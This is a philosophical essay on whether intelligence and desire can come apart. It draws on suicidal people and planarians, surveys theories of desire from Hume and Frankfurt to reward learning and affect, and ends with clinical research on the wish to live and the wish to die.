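# Can Intelligence and Desire Come Apart? Suicidal People, Planarians and What It Takes to Have Interests

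## What does it mean to say that intelligence and desire come apart?

Philosophers of mind ask whether a being must be intelligent to want anything, and whether an intelligent being must want anything at all. The answers matter in ethics because many moral philosophers hold that a being has a stake in what happens only if it wants things, or at least can feel. Some very simple animals may have such a stake if wanting takes little or no intelligence, but few animals do if it takes a good deal of thought.

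Two cases bring the question to a point. One is that of people who are intelligent and want to die. The other is that of planarians, small flatworms that withdraw from harm with a very simple brain. The cases come from separate literatures, one on suicide and one on the minds of simple animals, but side by side they suggest a short argument:

1. Some people who want to die are intelligent, and they do not want to survive.
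2. Planarians are not intelligent, but they seem to want to avoid harm.
3. So intelligence and desire are separate, and a being can have either one without the other.
4. Desire, and not intelligence, is what gives a being interests.
5. So a being with next to no intelligence, such as a planarian, can have interests.

Line 3 does not follow from lines 1 and 2, and no further fact about flatworms would change that. The argument is still appealing, and parts of it may be right.

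### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to solve varied problems and reach goals in many settings, whoever sets the goals. A navigator who plots a course to a port she has no wish to see is using her intelligence on someone else's goal. If intelligence meant skill at getting what one wants, it would require desire by definition, and there would be no need to ask whether it can exist without desire.

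Desire is a state of wanting something, but what else it requires is disputed. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists three main proposals for its core: that desires lead to action, that pleasure is their essence, and that they let us learn from reward. A preference requires less than a desire, only a ranking of one option over another that guides choice, whether or not anyone feels it or thinks about it.

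*Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, a philosophical paper on whether machines have a welfare, defines an individual's interests as the things whose satisfaction adds to its welfare and whose frustration reduces it. Having an interest in something is different from being interested in it, so a toddler can have an interest in a vaccination he tries to escape. A subject of interests is a being for whose own sake things can be good or bad. An engine is not one, because although oil is good for it, nobody changes the oil for the engine's sake.

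Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being has moral status if it matters morally in its own right and for its own sake. The chapter *Moral Status*, from a book on bioethics, gives three conditions for it: the being has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. Someone who destroys a beautiful painting for no reason may wrong its owner, but she does not wrong the painting, because it has no interests.

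### Having desires and caring which of them wins

The word "want" covers a great deal, and a distinction Harry Frankfurt drew in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) helps to sort it. Frankfurt starts by observing that we learn little from being told that A wants to do X. This can be true when the thought of X stirs no feeling in A, when A is unaware of wanting to do X, when A also wants to refrain from it, and even when A would rather die than do it. Frankfurt calls a desire to do or not to do something a first-order desire. He uses "will" more narrowly, for the desire that actually moves an agent to act, or would do so if the agent acted. An agent's will also differs from an intention, since a person can firmly intend to do one thing and then be moved by a stronger desire to do another.

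People also have desires about their desires. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for the drug so that he can understand them better. The physician may have no wish to take the drug, so he wants to have the desire without acting on it. Another man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks such volitions are essential to being a person. He calls a being with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton", and he counts very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons.

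He illustrates the difference with two addicts in the same physical condition. One hates his addiction and fights it without success. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with the desire to refrain, so giving in to the craving is a defeat for him. The other may feel the same conflicting desires, but he never thinks to ask which one he would like to act on, so neither outcome is a victory or a defeat for him.

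Frankfurt adds that the wanton may have "rational faculties of a high order" and may deliberate at length about how to get what he wants. So a being can reason well without caring which of its desires moves it. But Frankfurt holds that only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own will, so caring about one's will requires reason.

If planarians have desires, they are wantons, meaning that they have no desires about which of their desires should prevail. That is no evidence that they lack desires. Someone who wants to die may also strongly want that desire not to prevail, and is then more like an unwilling addict than like someone who has stopped wanting to live. The phrase "does not want to survive" doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

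### Why one exception is not enough

A dissociation is a case in which one capacity is present without another. It shows that the first does not require the second, but leaves open whether the second requires the first.

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber emphasized this asymmetry in 1955, in work on brain injury that Davies (2010) reconstructs in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Suppose a patient with such damage can still tell things apart by touch. Teuber saw that this doesn't establish that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch, because the damage might have impaired the more fragile of two abilities. Karl Lashley had reported a pattern of this sort in rats. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, in any region, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while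 the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50 per cent. This is no reason to think that rats have one faculty for hard mazes and another for easy ones. Teuber therefore required a second patient, with damage elsewhere, whose ability to tell things apart was impaired by touch but intact by sight. He called the two opposite patterns together a double dissociation.

Memory gives an even closer parallel. On one model that Davies describes, information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs, and more. The model accounts for the patient HM, who could no longer commit new events to long-term memory after surgery on both temporal lobes but kept his short-term memory. Short-term memory can therefore exist without long-term memory even though long-term memory depends on it. Desire and intelligence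 might be related in the same way, so that only a creature with desires can develop intelligence. A worm that had desires but no intelligence would be as consistent with this one-way dependence as with full independence.

To show that desire and intelligence are fully independent, one therefore needs desire without intelligence and also intelligence without desire. The possibilities are these:

| | Wants something | Wants nothing |
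|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | Most human adults, including people who want to die | No example from the two cases |
| Not intelligent | Planarians, if withdrawing from harm is a way of wanting | Rocks, and probably trees |

The argument wrongly puts the suicidal person in the top right cell. A person who wants to die still has a desire. "Does not want to survive" can mean that someone has no desire to survive, has a desire not to survive, or has no desires at all. Only someone with no desires at all would be an example of intelligence without desire. The case shows only that an intelligent person can lack one desire that most people have, or have it but have another that outweighs it.

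Other kinds of things may belong in the empty cell. *Machines as Moral Patients*, for instance, assumes that a machine could be intelligent without being conscious. But this assumption doesn't provide an actual example, and such a machine would lack desire only if desire requires consciousness.

A planarian that wanted things would show that desire can exist without intelligence, but not that wanting and thinking depend on separate mechanisms in humans. Davies argues that even a double dissociation does not prove that the mind has separate parts for the two tasks. Separate parts are only sometimes the best explanation. Psychologists who infer the structure of the mind from patients also assume that all uninjured people share one mental architecture, and people and flatworms do not share one.

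### Hume on what reason cannot do

The claim that thinking and wanting are different in kind is much older than neuropsychology. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave its best-known defence in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He was attacking the view that reason and passion fight for control of our conduct and that reason ought to win. According to Mattey's notes on the section, that view goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*.

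Hume argues that reason alone cannot move us to act. Reasoning, he says, is either about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or about causes and effects. Mathematics by itself moves nobody; a merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will settle it. By reasoning about causes, we learn that one thing leads to another, but if we are indifferent to both, learning this doesn't move us. Reason cannot restrain the will either, because only a contrary impulse can check an impulse, and reason cannot produce one. Hume therefore concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

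Hume supports this by arguing that a passion, unlike a belief, represents nothing, any more than being thirsty or five foot high does. It therefore cannot get the world wrong or conflict with reason. We may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief that something exists, or when it leads us to choose means that will not work, but even then the fault lies in the judgement. On this view, a man who chose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness would not be reasoning badly. Hume also counts "the love of life" among the calm passions, instincts that disturb the mind so little that we mistake them for conclusions of reason.

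If Hume is right, intelligence does not supply the desire to go on living, and losing that desire need not be a failure of intelligence. This gives some support to line 1 of the argument. Kantians reject Hume's premise because they think reason can itself motivate us. But even if we grant the premise, Hume offers no case of intelligence without desire. The man who accepts ruin for a stranger's comfort does so because he cares about the stranger. On Hume's account, a mind with reason but no passions would never do anything, and one may doubt whether something that pursues no goal, its own or anyone else's, has much intelligence in the sense used here.

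### Feinberg on who can have interests

The clearest source for line 4, which ties interests to desire, is *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (Feinberg, 1974). Feinberg argues for the "interest principle", that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have or can have interests. He gives two reasons. First, it must be possible to represent a holder of rights, and one can represent a being only by representing its interests. Second, a holder of rights must be able to benefit in its own person, which a being with no good of its own cannot do.

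Feinberg uses the Taj Mahal as an example of a thing without interests. People may have a duty to maintain it, but they do so for the sake of a nation's pride or of those who love art, never for the building's own sake. He suspects that mere things lack interests because they have no "conative life", which includes conscious wishes and hopes, urges and impulses, unconscious drives and goals, and latent tendencies and directions of growth. He says interests are somehow built out of these.

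Read literally, the end of that list would include trees, since they have a direction of growth. Feinberg excludes them a few pages later with an argument that matters a good deal for the planarian. He argues that desires presuppose something like belief. A creature may want a thing because it seems to have a feature the creature is after, or because the creature expects it to lead to something else it wants. In either case the creature must take the world to be a certain way, if only through what he calls a brute expectation. A creature that came into existence already "wound up" to pursue some end, with no such awareness, would have a propensity and not a desire. He concludes that "mindless creatures have no interests of their own".

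Feinberg, the philosopher who does most to support line 4, therefore gives only qualified support to line 3. He holds that interests require desires, and that desires require at least rudimentary cognition. Such cognition is far less than intelligence in the sense of solving varied problems in many settings, so a simple animal might have it without being intelligent in that sense. But moving away from a harmful stimulus is not enough to show that an animal has even rudimentary cognition.

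### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on three doubtful assumptions. One is that wanting to survive is the mark of desire, so a person who doesn't want to survive has no desires. Frankfurt's and Hume's examples count against this, because the people in them want many things without regard to their own survival.

Whether avoiding harm is the same as wanting to avoid it depends on what a desire is. The two are nearly the same on the theory that desires are dispositions to act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held. They are different on Feinberg's view, and on that of *Moral Status*, where wanting something means caring about it and caring is impossible without pleasant or unpleasant experience. In *Pleasure and Desire*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers also separates desires that involve feeling from goal states, which he thinks many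 philosophers confuse with them.

The remaining assumption, which Feinberg accepted, is that interests come from desire. *Moral Status* bases them on sentience instead, but it also holds that every being with desires is sentient, so the two views disagree only about beings that can feel but want nothing. *Machines as Moral Patients* allows, at least for the sake of argument, a further kind of interest that comes from being organised towards goals and doesn't require a mind. If there are such interests, a planarian would have them whether or not it wants anything, and so would a tree.

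## What does it take to have a desire?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what desire requires. Some hold that only creatures with a language can want anything. Others think an animal needs little more than a way to rank the few things it can do. Most of the disagreement is over how much thinking desire takes, so the theories below run roughly from those that require the most intelligence to those that require the least. Theories that tie desire to feeling come last because they are hard to place in this order. They require emotion but specify little about intelligence.

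### Davidson's argument from language

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that a creature without language has no desires at all. He treated desire as a propositional attitude, a stance such as believing, hoping or wanting that someone takes towards a proposition, for example that it will rain. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out his main argument in three premises:

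1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

If all three are true, a creature without language has no propositional attitudes, and so no desires.

Davidson holds the first premise because he thinks attitudes get their content from related beliefs. Suppose a dog chases a cat and then barks up an oak, and we say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Thinking of something as an oak, or even as a tree, requires many beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and have leaves or needles. Hoping or wishing that the cat had gone up the tree requires the same beliefs, and a desire without any related beliefs would not be a desire for anything in particular.

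Davidson used surprise to support the second premise. Someone believes she has a coin in her pocket, turns the pocket out and finds nothing. To feel surprise, and not merely a jolt, she must recognize that her belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that any creature with a stock of beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise.

The third premise rests on the idea that a belief can be right or wrong, so anyone who has the concept of belief understands that the world is a certain way regardless of what anyone thinks. Davidson held that we gain this understanding by talking with others about things we both respond to, much as a surveyor works out a distance by taking sightings from two points. He admitted that he could not show this was the only way to gain it.

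He also admitted that we explain and predict what dogs and frogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that we have no better general method. But someone who knew nothing of engineering might likewise have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile than to suppose, mistakenly, that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Attributing desires to something can therefore help us predict its movements even if it has none. This point holds even if the argument from language fails, and it matters more for simpler animals.

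Roskies thinks the argument fails because "the concept of belief" can mean several things. In a demanding sense, having the concept requires understanding that other people can believe something false. Most developmental psychologists think children first understand this at about four. Yet children of two and three say things like "I want the green monkey", and nobody seriously doubts that they want it. So the second premise is false if the concept is meant in this sense. Some experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If those experiments are sound, the third premise is false instead.

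In a much weaker sense, having the concept of belief means only grasping that things may not be as one takes them to be. Davidson's appeal to surprise suggests that he had this sense in mind. But creatures without language seem to grasp this too. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen while they watched. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Non-human primates also look longer when something violates their expectations.

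A middle sense, between these, is the ability to attribute mental states to others. Roskies cites a study in which low-ranking primates approached food in the presence of a dominant male only when he could not see the food, though she concedes that the evidence for this sense is less clear. She thinks Davidson's argument persuades people because they understand the concept of belief in a weak sense in the second premise and a strong sense in the third, though no single sense makes both premises true.

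A defender of Davidson could answer that the infants show no surprise in his sense. Perhaps they stare because their brains register a mismatch, without thinking that they were wrong. Roskies holds that an infant who compares what it expected with what it sees, and trusts its eyes over its expectation, already distinguishes the two. It is debatable whether this amounts to a *concept* of anything, but it is hard to see why believing should require more. A dog can have a stomach without having the concept of a stomach, and we do not usually think a creature needs the concept of a thing to have it.

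All this removes one reason for denying desires to animals, and Roskies claims only that much. On Davidson's view, a being can have desires only if it is intelligent enough to speak and to interpret other speakers. This would rule out both the planarian and the dog.

### Frey, Regan and the hungry infant

R. G. Frey, a philosopher who opposed animal rights, reached a similar conclusion. According to MDWiki's *Raymond Frey*, he argued that animals have no interests because interests depend on desires, desires on beliefs, and beliefs on language.

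Frey's best-known example, in *Interests and Rights* (1980), is a book collector who wants to own a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one. Without this belief, Frey argued, the collector would not have the desire. Frey took the belief to be that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. A creature without language cannot believe that a sentence is true, so on his account it cannot have a belief of this kind, or any desire that depends on one. He made the same argument about a cat that seems to believe a door is locked. He saw no reason to think that a cat, a baby or anything else without language ever has a sentence in mind.

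*R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008) reproduces a passage from Frey's book in which he insists that animals are conscious and can suffer. He denied them only the reflective awareness that lets us see our experiences and acts as our own. But if animals suffer and have no desires, a dog can be in agony without wanting the agony to stop. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory.

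The step from beliefs to sentences is also weak. A German collector and an English one can believe the same thing about their shelves, though they would express it in different sentences. The Gutenberg Bible is also an odd example to generalise from, because nobody could want one without knowing something about books, whereas wanting a drink of water doesn't take comparable knowledge.

Tom Regan, the American philosopher who wrote *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), replied that Frey had not ruled out simple desires, which don't depend on any belief about what one lacks. A dog may just want the bone. Frey had tried to rule out such desires with a dilemma. If the dog is aware that it wants the bone, it must have the self-awareness that Frey denied to animals. If it is not aware, all its desires are unconscious, and Frey thought it made little sense to credit a creature with desires of which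 it could never be aware. Neither half of the dilemma is convincing. A person can feel thirst without judging that she is the one who is thirsty, so being aware of a want need not require self-awareness. And many philosophers think that desires can guide behaviour while their owner is unaware of them.

Frey accepted that his argument applies to infants, so that a hungry baby does not want milk. But a baby searches for the breast, protests when someone takes it away and stops feeding when full. Plants do none of this, so it is hard for him to reply that the baby merely needs milk, as a plant needs water. Regan argued that a child who had no beliefs before learning a language could hardly learn one. To learn the word "ball" from a parent who holds up a ball, the child must already believe that the parent is holding up that object. Some beliefs must therefore come before language, and nothing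 prevents desires from coming before it too. Feinberg also held that desires require something like belief, but he asked only for a brute expectation, which an infant can presumably have.

### Desires as partners of beliefs

Most philosophers of mind require less for desire than Davidson and Frey do. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, describes an influential view that Robert Stalnaker, Michael Smith and others have defended. On this view, a desire is a state that combines with an agent's beliefs to produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the agent desires. Philosophers call the view functional because it defines desire by what desire does.

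Stalnaker defines desire and belief together. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. For example, a man who walks to the fridge may want milk and believe there is some inside. If he then notices the carton on the table, he turns round because his belief has changed, even though he still wants milk.

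Smith illustrates the difference between belief and desire by asking what happens when the world doesn't match them. When the man opens the fridge and sees no milk, he tends to stop believing there is milk in it but keep wanting some, which may lead him to go to the shop.

Language and consciousness are not part of these definitions. How much intelligence they require depends on what counts as a belief. If any internal state that steers behaviour counts, a thermostat believes that the room is cold and wants it warmer, and Davidson's missile really does want to hit the aeroplane. If a belief is information that a creature can use for more than one purpose, the missile has no beliefs, because it can use what it detects only to steer. Desire in this sense may not even be limited to individual organisms. Mogensen notes that there are good philosophical reasons to think that corporations have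 beliefs and desires over and above those of their members.

Having a desire does not require reflection either. Wilcox (2017), in *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, argues that sentient animals act on motivating reasons in the same sense as people do. His account of agency includes beliefs and desires but no conscious reasoning about them. This looks right for much of human life too, since someone who reaches for a glass because he is thirsty has usually not thought about whether to do so.

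On the functional view, no single act can establish that an animal has a desire, because some combination of belief and desire will fit almost any movement. An animal that shrinks from heat might want to avoid injury or to be somewhere cooler, or it might want nothing and be moving by reflex. We can tell these apart only from a pattern of behaviour.

### Two tests in the laboratory

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990) for deciding whether an animal's action comes from a belief and a desire. An action meets the belief criterion if it depends on what the animal has learned about the action's effects, and the desire criterion if it depends on how much the animal currently values the outcome. Psychologists call action that meets both criteria goal-directed.

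Behaviour that looks purposeful can fail the belief criterion. Running towards food had always worked for the chicks that Wayne Hershberger studied, but apparently that was not because they knew it worked. Hershberger made a bowl of food retreat when a chick ran towards it and approach when the chick ran away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl and showed little sign of learning.

Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the standard experiment for the desire criterion in 1981. They taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also gave the rats a second kind from time to time, whatever the rats did, so every rat knew both foods. They then took the lever away, let the rats eat one of the foods, and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill and puts them off whatever they have just eaten. Some rats were put off the food they had earned by pressing, and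 others were put off the free food.

Finally the lever came back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats that had developed an aversion to the food they used to earn pressed it less than rats averse to the free food.

The design rules out other explanations. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Both had earned rewards by pressing the lever, so a habit formed by reward would have been equally strong in each. And because the lever delivered no food during the test, the rats could not learn by pressing it that it led to a food they now disliked. They must have remembered which food the lever produced and combined this memory with their new dislike of that food.

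Adams later found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing the lever out of habit, even after the food had lost its appeal. So the same movement can come from a desire for a particular outcome or from habit, and watching the movement alone cannot show which.

Passing both tests takes some intelligence. An animal must learn what its action causes, remember it, and combine this with what it has learned elsewhere about the outcome. This requires far less intelligence than language does, and an animal might manage it with one lever and one food without being very good at solving problems in general.

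Failing these tests is weaker evidence than passing them, because an animal may want the food but be unable to work out how its action leads to it. Likewise, a smoker who lights a cigarette out of habit may well crave it.

### Desire as what makes something a reward

Another family of theories explains desire in terms of learning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske treated a basic desire as a state that makes certain outcomes rewarding, meaning that they make an animal more likely to repeat whatever preceded them. On this view, one can find out what an animal wants by testing which outcomes reward it. Water rewards a thirsty rat but not one that has drunk its fill, because only the thirsty rat is in the state that counts as wanting water.

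Timothy Schroeder defended the reward-learning proposal in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). On his theory, to want something for its own sake is for the brain's representation of it to help drive the reward-learning signal. Acting on the desire and feeling pleasure when it is satisfied are normal effects of wanting, but wanting does not consist in either.

Computer scientists have worked out how such a signal could operate. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, describes a method called temporal difference learning, in which a system compares the reward it gets with the reward it expected and uses the error to adjust what it will do next time. In a standard form the error is

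error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the total reward the system predicts from its present situation onwards, V(next) is the same prediction for the situation it reaches next, and r is any reward it receives on the way. γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the system adds a fraction of the error to V(now).

Suppose an animal comes to a spot where it expects nothing, finds a drop of juice worth 1, and expects nothing afterwards. The error is 1. If the animal corrects its estimate by a fifth of the error each time, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, then to 0.49, and so on towards 1. The error shrinks as the estimate grows, until the animal fully expects the juice and learns nothing more from it.

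Some neurons behave much like this. Spurrett cites work by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, who reported in 1997 that the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain did not change when an expected reward arrived, but rose sharply when something unexpectedly signalled that a reward would come later. So the neurons seemed to track errors in prediction rather than pleasure or reward as such.

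Having a desire requires only modest intelligence. An animal must detect some features of its situation and learn from reward, but it need not understand why its actions bring rewards. A simple learner of this kind would fail Adams and Dickinson's test. It stores a value for pressing the lever, and that value doesn't change when the animal falls ill after eating the pellets somewhere else. The value would drop only after the animal pressed again and got the food it now disliked. Dretske and Schroeder can still count the animal as having wanted the food, because it learned to press by getting the food. Heyes and Dickinson would call the pressing a habit. The two pairs disagree about whether acting on a desire includes knowing how one's action leads to the thing one wants.

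### Why preferences might come before beliefs

A still weaker requirement drops the link with learning and keeps only the ranking of options. An animal that does without such a ranking helps show why evolution might produce one. Spurrett recounts an example from Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, in which a cockroach has hair cells that respond to a gust of air and make it run. Predators cause enough of these gusts to make running worth the effort. Because a single cue triggers a single response, the cockroach doesn't need to weigh options against each other.

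Sterelny argues that such arrangements stop working well when the cues an animal can detect are poor guides to what matters. Some animals then evolve the ability to combine several cues and to use the result in more than one way. He thinks the states that do this are similar to beliefs. Spurrett points out that philosophers have written far more about how such states evolved than about how desires did, although nobody expects evolution to produce "disinterested epistemologists".

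In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) gives a reason for preferences to evolve. Every action uses energy, water and time, may risk meeting a predator, and keeps the animal from doing something else. Actions also meet different needs, such as food, drink, rest, shelter and mates, and some needs are more urgent than others at any given time. A watering hole with a lion near it may be worth a visit to a very thirsty antelope but not to one that has just drunk. One way to handle this is to assign each available action an expected value on a common scale and to revise the values as the body and its surroundings change. Spurrett calls the states that do this preferences. They are real states inside the animal, so behaving as if it were maximising something is not enough for an animal to have them.

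Sterelny gives preferences a smaller role. He argues that the parts of one body share interests, so signals about its needs tend to be honest and reliable. Spurrett thinks this is too optimistic. Artificial sweeteners, for example, set off receptors that evolved to detect digestible sugar. Receptors for cold outnumber receptors for warmth by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The body therefore has to combine many uneven signals before it can tell whether to seek warmth. Even if each signal were accurate, deciding which need to meet first would still be hard.

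A bolder claim is that preferences could have evolved before anything like belief. Spurrett bases this on "model-free" reward-learning systems, which learn the best action in each situation without storing any picture of how one situation leads to another. These systems have preferences but nothing resembling beliefs. An animal with beliefs but no preferences, however, would gain nothing from what it knew. If this is right, simple wanting does not depend on thinking, though thinking is useful only to an animal that wants something.

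Spurrett cautions that these systems show preferences without beliefs are possible in principle, but not whether any animal ever worked that way. A chess program may count as model-free, but its designers give it the full position on the board, whereas an animal would have to work out its surroundings from its senses. Many of these systems also have no body to control.

It is also doubtful whether preferences are desires. In the 2018 paper, Spurrett describes them as more modest. Most theories treat a desire as a state of the whole person, often a conscious one, that can be among her reasons for acting, and a preference need not be any of these things. The later paper treats preferences as a minimal kind of desire, or a forerunner of it. Spurrett thinks some insects and other invertebrates plausibly have them. Evidence that a simple animal has preferences would be that it weighs one need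 against another, instead of giving each cue a fixed response like the cockroach's.

### Wanting without liking

Nothing so far requires that an animal enjoy what it wants. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has produced evidence that wanting and enjoying can occur without each other.

Berridge measures liking by facial reactions. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and human babies do much the same. Rats that lose almost all their dopamine will starve next to food unless someone feeds them. Yet such rats still made the usual expressions of liking when Berridge and his colleagues gave them sugar. Conversely, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make a rat eat greedily without any increase in its signs of liking, and mutant mice with extra dopamine work harder for a sweet reward without appearing to like it more.

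These results are a double dissociation of the kind Teuber asked for, and they are evidence against the theory that pleasure is the essence of desire. They also fit what some people with addictions report. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could crave the drug intensely but get no pleasure from it.

A rat's facial expressions are only indirect evidence of what it feels, if it feels anything. Berridge also distinguishes "wanting" in quotation marks, the pull of a sight or smell that signals reward, from wanting in the everyday sense, which can involve a conscious goal such as finishing a degree. His rat experiments provide evidence about the pull, so someone who thinks that only everyday wanting is really desire can accept all of his findings.

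### Desire as a feeling

As president, George H. W. Bush said of giving in to some of the Democrats' demands, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to". Everyone understands what he meant, but the remark makes little sense on the functional view, which implies that if Bush agreed on purpose, he must have wanted to. Mogensen uses the remark to introduce a distinction from the philosophers Wayne Sumner and Chris Heathwood. A person has a behavioural desire for something if she is disposed to bring it about, for whatever reason. She has an attitudinal desire for it if she finds it appealing or looks forward to it. Bush had a behavioural desire to compromise but no attitudinal one.

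Or take someone who leaves the last slice of pizza, although it looks delicious, because he doesn't want to be the person who takes it. In the behavioural sense he gets what he most wants, but he has still given up the only option that appealed to him. Sumner and Heathwood drew the distinction because they thought only attitudinal desires bear on how well a person's life goes.

Mogensen holds that attitudinal desire involves a positive affective state towards the thing one wants, or a disposition to have one. Affective states include emotions, moods and bodily states such as pain. One influential model classifies them by how aroused the subject is and how positive or negative the state is. Researchers disagree about what makes a state positive or negative, and Mogensen leaves this open. He treats aversion as the opposite of attitudinal desire, involving a negative affective state. On this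 account, an animal that moves away from harm has at most a behavioural desire to escape it, unless it is also in something like a state of fear.

This requirement has almost nothing to do with intelligence, so a simple animal capable of fear could have an aversion, while a brilliant strategist might have no attitudinal desires. It is less clear whether the affect has to be conscious. Even Freud thought that unconscious emotions were impossible, and Eden Lin takes attitudinal desire to consist partly in feeling a certain way about its object. But many psychologists and philosophers now think that emotions can occur without conscious feeling. Mogensen gives the example of a driver who loses control of a car and is too busy avoiding a crash to notice any fear. The driver sees how deeply his fingernails have dug into the steering wheel only when the car stops.

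Berridge and Piotr Winkielman found more systematic evidence in a series of experiments. They showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for anyone to see them consciously, and then offered a lemon-lime drink. The faces made no difference to how people said they felt, but thirsty people who had seen happy faces poured and drank more than those who had seen angry ones. Winkielman and Berridge concluded that the faces had set off affective reactions that people could not detect even when asked to attend to their feelings.

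Critics reply that the subjects may have felt something too slight or too brief to report, which is hard to rule out. In earlier experiments, other subliminal images did change how people said they felt, so such reports can detect some subliminal effects, but those images may have had stronger effects. Berridge's own work also suggests that wanting can change without any positive or negative feeling, so a change in how much people drink may reflect only a change in how much they want the drink. And because the subjects were all conscious, even if some of their affect was unconscious, it does not follow that a creature with no consciousness could have any. Mogensen claims only that the evidence makes unconscious attitudinal desire worth taking seriously, and it seems to support that.

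In animals that cannot report their feelings, researchers look for states that outlast their cause and grow with it. Fruit flies moved and hopped more the more often a predator-like shadow passed over them, and they took tens of seconds to calm down. The number of passes also affected whether hungry flies stayed at food. The anti-anxiety drug diazepam made flies more willing to explore open spaces, which they otherwise avoid. Mogensen takes such findings as evidence of emotion-like states in flies, although he thinks we can have only limited confidence that flies are conscious. Agitation alone could be arousal that is neither positive nor negative. The effect on feeding is better evidence that the state was negative, because it suggests that the state counted against staying.

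The table sets the theories side by side.

| Theory | What a desire requires | Intelligence needed | Observable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Beliefs, the concept of belief and language | That of a speaker who can interpret others | Conversation |
| Frey | A belief that some sentence is true | Command of sentences | Use of sentences |
| Functional view | A state that works with beliefs to produce behaviour | Enough to act differently when beliefs change | Different routes to the same outcome |
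| Goal-directed action | Knowledge of what an action produces, and sensitivity to the outcome's current value | Enough to combine separate pieces of learning, as rats can | Reversing the effect of an action; devaluing the outcome |
| Reward learning | A state that makes an outcome rewarding | The ability to learn from reward | Whether the outcome strengthens the behaviour before it |
| Preference | A ranking of available actions by expected value | Little, and perhaps no beliefs | Trade-offs that shift with needs and costs |
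| Behavioural desire | A disposition to bring something about | Little, unless the disposition has to work through beliefs | Persistent pursuit |
| Attitudinal desire | A positive affective state towards the thing wanted | Almost none, but the being must have affect | Reports in people; lasting, graded states in animals |

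## What do people who want to die want?

A person who wants to die wants something, though what she wants is unusual. If she acts on the wish, or feels drawn to what she imagines death to be like, she meets at least one of the standards for having a desire. An adult who can talk about the wish also meets Davidson's and Frey's language requirement.

Having any desires at all is different from having a particular desire. A man who has lost his appetite may still want sleep or company, and a woman who no longer wants to live may still want relief, or want her children to be all right. Severe depression can dull so many desires that a person comes close to having none. But someone who wanted nothing would have no more reason to seek death than to seek anything else. Suicidal crises usually pass, and crisis lines, doctors and emergency services can help.

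### The wish to live and the wish to die

In 1977 the psychologist Maria Kovacs and the psychiatrist Aaron Beck published a study of people who had attempted suicide. They treated the suicidal state as a struggle between a wish to live and a wish to die. If the two wishes are opposite ends of one scale, a stronger wish to die means a weaker wish to live, but if they are on separate scales, a person can have both wishes strongly, or neither. *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances*, a paper for clinicians who assess suicide risk, recommends asking patients to rate each wish from 1 to 10 and tracking the two ratings separately. Two patients might both rate their wish to die at 8, while one rates her wish to live at 9 and the other rates his at 1.

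Brown and colleagues (2005), in *The Internal Struggle Between the Wish to Die and the Wish to Live*, tested whether the balance between the two wishes predicts suicide. Of 6,891 patients assessed at a University of Pennsylvania psychiatric clinic between 1975 and 1995, they analysed the 5,814 with complete records, 44 of whom later died by suicide. They divided these patients into two groups according to the difference between each patient's two wishes. Those whose wish to die was stronger relative to their wish to live died by suicide at about six and a half times the rate of the others. The difference still predicted suicide after the researchers allowed for age, earlier attempts, time in psychiatric hospital, unemployment, major depression and bipolar disorder.

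The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 44 deaths. Fewer than one patient in 130 died by suicide, so even a large difference in rates is little help in predicting what any one patient will do. Subtracting one wish from the other also loses information, because a patient with two equally strong wishes gets the same score as a patient with two equally weak ones. The study therefore shows that the balance matters, but not how often patients have both wishes at once.

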